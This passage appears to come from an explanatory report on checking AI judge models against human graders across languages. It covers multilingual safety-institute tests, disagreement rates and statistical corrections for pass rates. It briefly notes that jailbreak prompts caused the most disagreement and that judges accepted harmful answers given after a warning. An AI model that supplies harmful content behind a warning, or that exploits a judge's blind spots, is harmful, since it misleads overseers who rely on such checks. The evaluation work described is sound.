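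This is a better design than a general rubric because the judge doesn't need to know the facts. But OpenAI doesn't report how often the judge agrees with the experts. The languages include Bengali and Odia, where the PARIKSHA study found that an earlier GPT judge agreed especially poorly with people. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across languages because the questions differ between them.

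*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), guidance from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. It advises developers to validate judges separately for each language and cultural context before relying on them. It also advises reporting results by language, and by dialect or script where relevant, along with how much the raters disagreed.

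Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a joint exercise that tested a judge model in ten languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented it in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), and Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes put harmful and harmless prompts to Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in each language. A third model, not named in the 2026 report, judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People then labelled the same answers.

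The judge and the people disagreed on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu, 10.6 percent in Mandarin, 8.9 percent in Farsi, 8.3 percent in French and 6.7 percent in Korean. In Cantonese, English, Malay and Swahili, they disagreed on 5 percent or less. In the most common kind of disagreement, the chatbot gave harmful information after a warning, and the judge accepted the answer.

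These percentages look low partly because most answers were acceptable. On average, people accepted 85.1 percent of one chatbot's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's. A program that accepted every answer would therefore have disagreed with people about 21 percent of the time, only slightly more often than the judge did in Japanese.

The ranking of the languages is also uncertain. Each institute labelled its own languages, usually with few people, so the Japanese team may have been stricter. The Cantonese test left out jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules. These prompts caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages. The labellers also had to explain why they disagreed with the judge, so they probably saw its verdicts, which may have influenced their own. Vij and colleagues recommend blind testing in future.

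The exercise assessed safety, not fluency, but language problems made some answers hard to label. Some answers mixed languages in every test language except English and French, and gibberish was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. One Telugu answer about a man in Yokohama was partly incomprehensible and switched into English to discuss Reese Witherspoon. Neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable" fits such an answer well, so the institutes added a "not applicable" label. Vij and colleagues also suggest separate labels for mixed languages, gibberish and invented facts. They regard the judge as a useful baseline that still needs human oversight.

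### Validating a judge in one language

A developer can run a small version of such a test. The simplest kind uses pass/fail verdicts and has four steps:

1. Define a pass for each quality separately. For fluency, it might be a grade of at least 4 out of 5.
2. Draw a random sample of the chatbot's real answers in the language, whatever verdict the judge gave them. If native speakers see only the answers that the judge rejected, nobody will learn how many bad answers it passed.
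3. Have several native speakers grade every answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. Settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance, such as a majority vote.
4. Count how many of the good answers the judge passed (its sensitivity) and how many of the bad ones it rejected (its specificity).

If the speakers often disagree with one another, the rubric needs revision before anyone adjusts the judge. The method uses their final verdict as the truth, so their mistakes will distort both counts. To assess factual accuracy, they also need sources to check the answers against.

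### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers in Hindi and 1,000 in Swahili and passes 80 percent in each language. It passes 95 percent of the good answers in both languages, but rejects 60 percent of the bad answers in Hindi and only 40 percent in Swahili. This could happen with a judge that scores one language more generously than another.

The judge's pass rate p has two parts, the good answers it passes and the bad answers it fails to reject:

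p = s × g + (1 − r) × (1 − g)

Here g is the true share of good answers, s is the sensitivity and r is the specificity. Multiplying out gives p = (s + r − 1) × g + (1 − r), and solving for g gives

g = (p + r − 1) / (s + r − 1)

For Hindi, g is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73 percent. For Swahili it is 0.20 / 0.35, or about 57 percent. The numbers of answers show how the same pass rate can arise from such different quality:

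| | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 727 | 571 |
| Good answers that the judge passes | 691 | 543 |
| Bad answers | 273 | 429 |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 109 | 257 |
| All answers that the judge passes | 800 | 800 |

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contains the same derivation, with the condition that s + r − 1 is not zero. If it is zero, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about quality.

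### How many human grades it takes

The corrected figure is only as good as the estimates of s and r, which come from a limited number of human grades. Lee and colleagues give the approximate standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in g:

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − g)² × r(1 − r)/m₀ + g² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ) / (s + r − 1)

n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the human sample. The 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard error. Dividing by s + r − 1 nearly doubles the uncertainty for Hindi, where this term is 0.55, and nearly triples it for Swahili, where it is 0.35.

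A developer who already has human grades could also ignore the judge and report the share of good answers in the human sample. A method called PPI++ combines the two approaches:

g = share of good answers in the human sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the human sample)

If the judge passes 80 percent of the other answers but only 76 percent of the human sample, the sample was probably a little worse than usual, and the formula raises the estimate. The weight λ is close to zero for a poor judge. With 100 randomly chosen answers graded by people in each language, the invented example gives these margins:

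| Method | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 80% ± 2 | 80% ± 2 |
| Judge's pass rate, corrected | 73% ± 12 | 57% ± 21 |
| Human grades alone | 73% ± 9 | 57% ± 10 |
| Human grades adjusted with PPI++ | 73% ± 7 | 57% ± 9 |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest margin and is wrong in both languages. The corrected rate is right on average, but its margins are so wide that the developer couldn't tell whether Hindi is better. Human grades alone do better here. Reducing the Swahili margin to 5 points would take about 380 human grades without the judge, but about 1,600 with the correction, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of other answers.

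The correction is more useful with a better judge. By Lee and colleagues' formulas, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right about 85 percent of the time before the corrected rate can be more precise than human grades alone. At that accuracy, the corrected rate is more precise only if about half of the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

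### Error rates do not transfer safely

A judge's error rates measured on one set of answers may not hold for another. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if new answers are better or worse overall than those in the human sample, provided that s and r stay the same. That condition is hard to check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. Its sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity 91 out of 94. The researchers then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs in which people had written both comments. The sample had contained no such pairs, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the rates held for them.

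A judge's error rates can change even when only the chatbot it grades changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judge answers by two smaller models to English exam questions. On biology questions, s + r − 1 for Mistral Large was 0.38 with answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 with answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better one look clearly worse. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ was more stable, partly because it uses separate human grades for each model.

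Fiedler did not compare languages, but the same arithmetic applies. If the developer in the example used the Hindi error rates for Swahili, the corrected Swahili rate would also be 73 percent, and the gap between the languages would disappear. Each language therefore needs its own human-labelled sample, and so does each new chatbot, judge or judge prompt.

Even with the right error rates, the correction applies only to the overall pass rate. Of the 800 Swahili answers that the judge passed, 257 are bad, and someone who reads Swahili would still have to find them.
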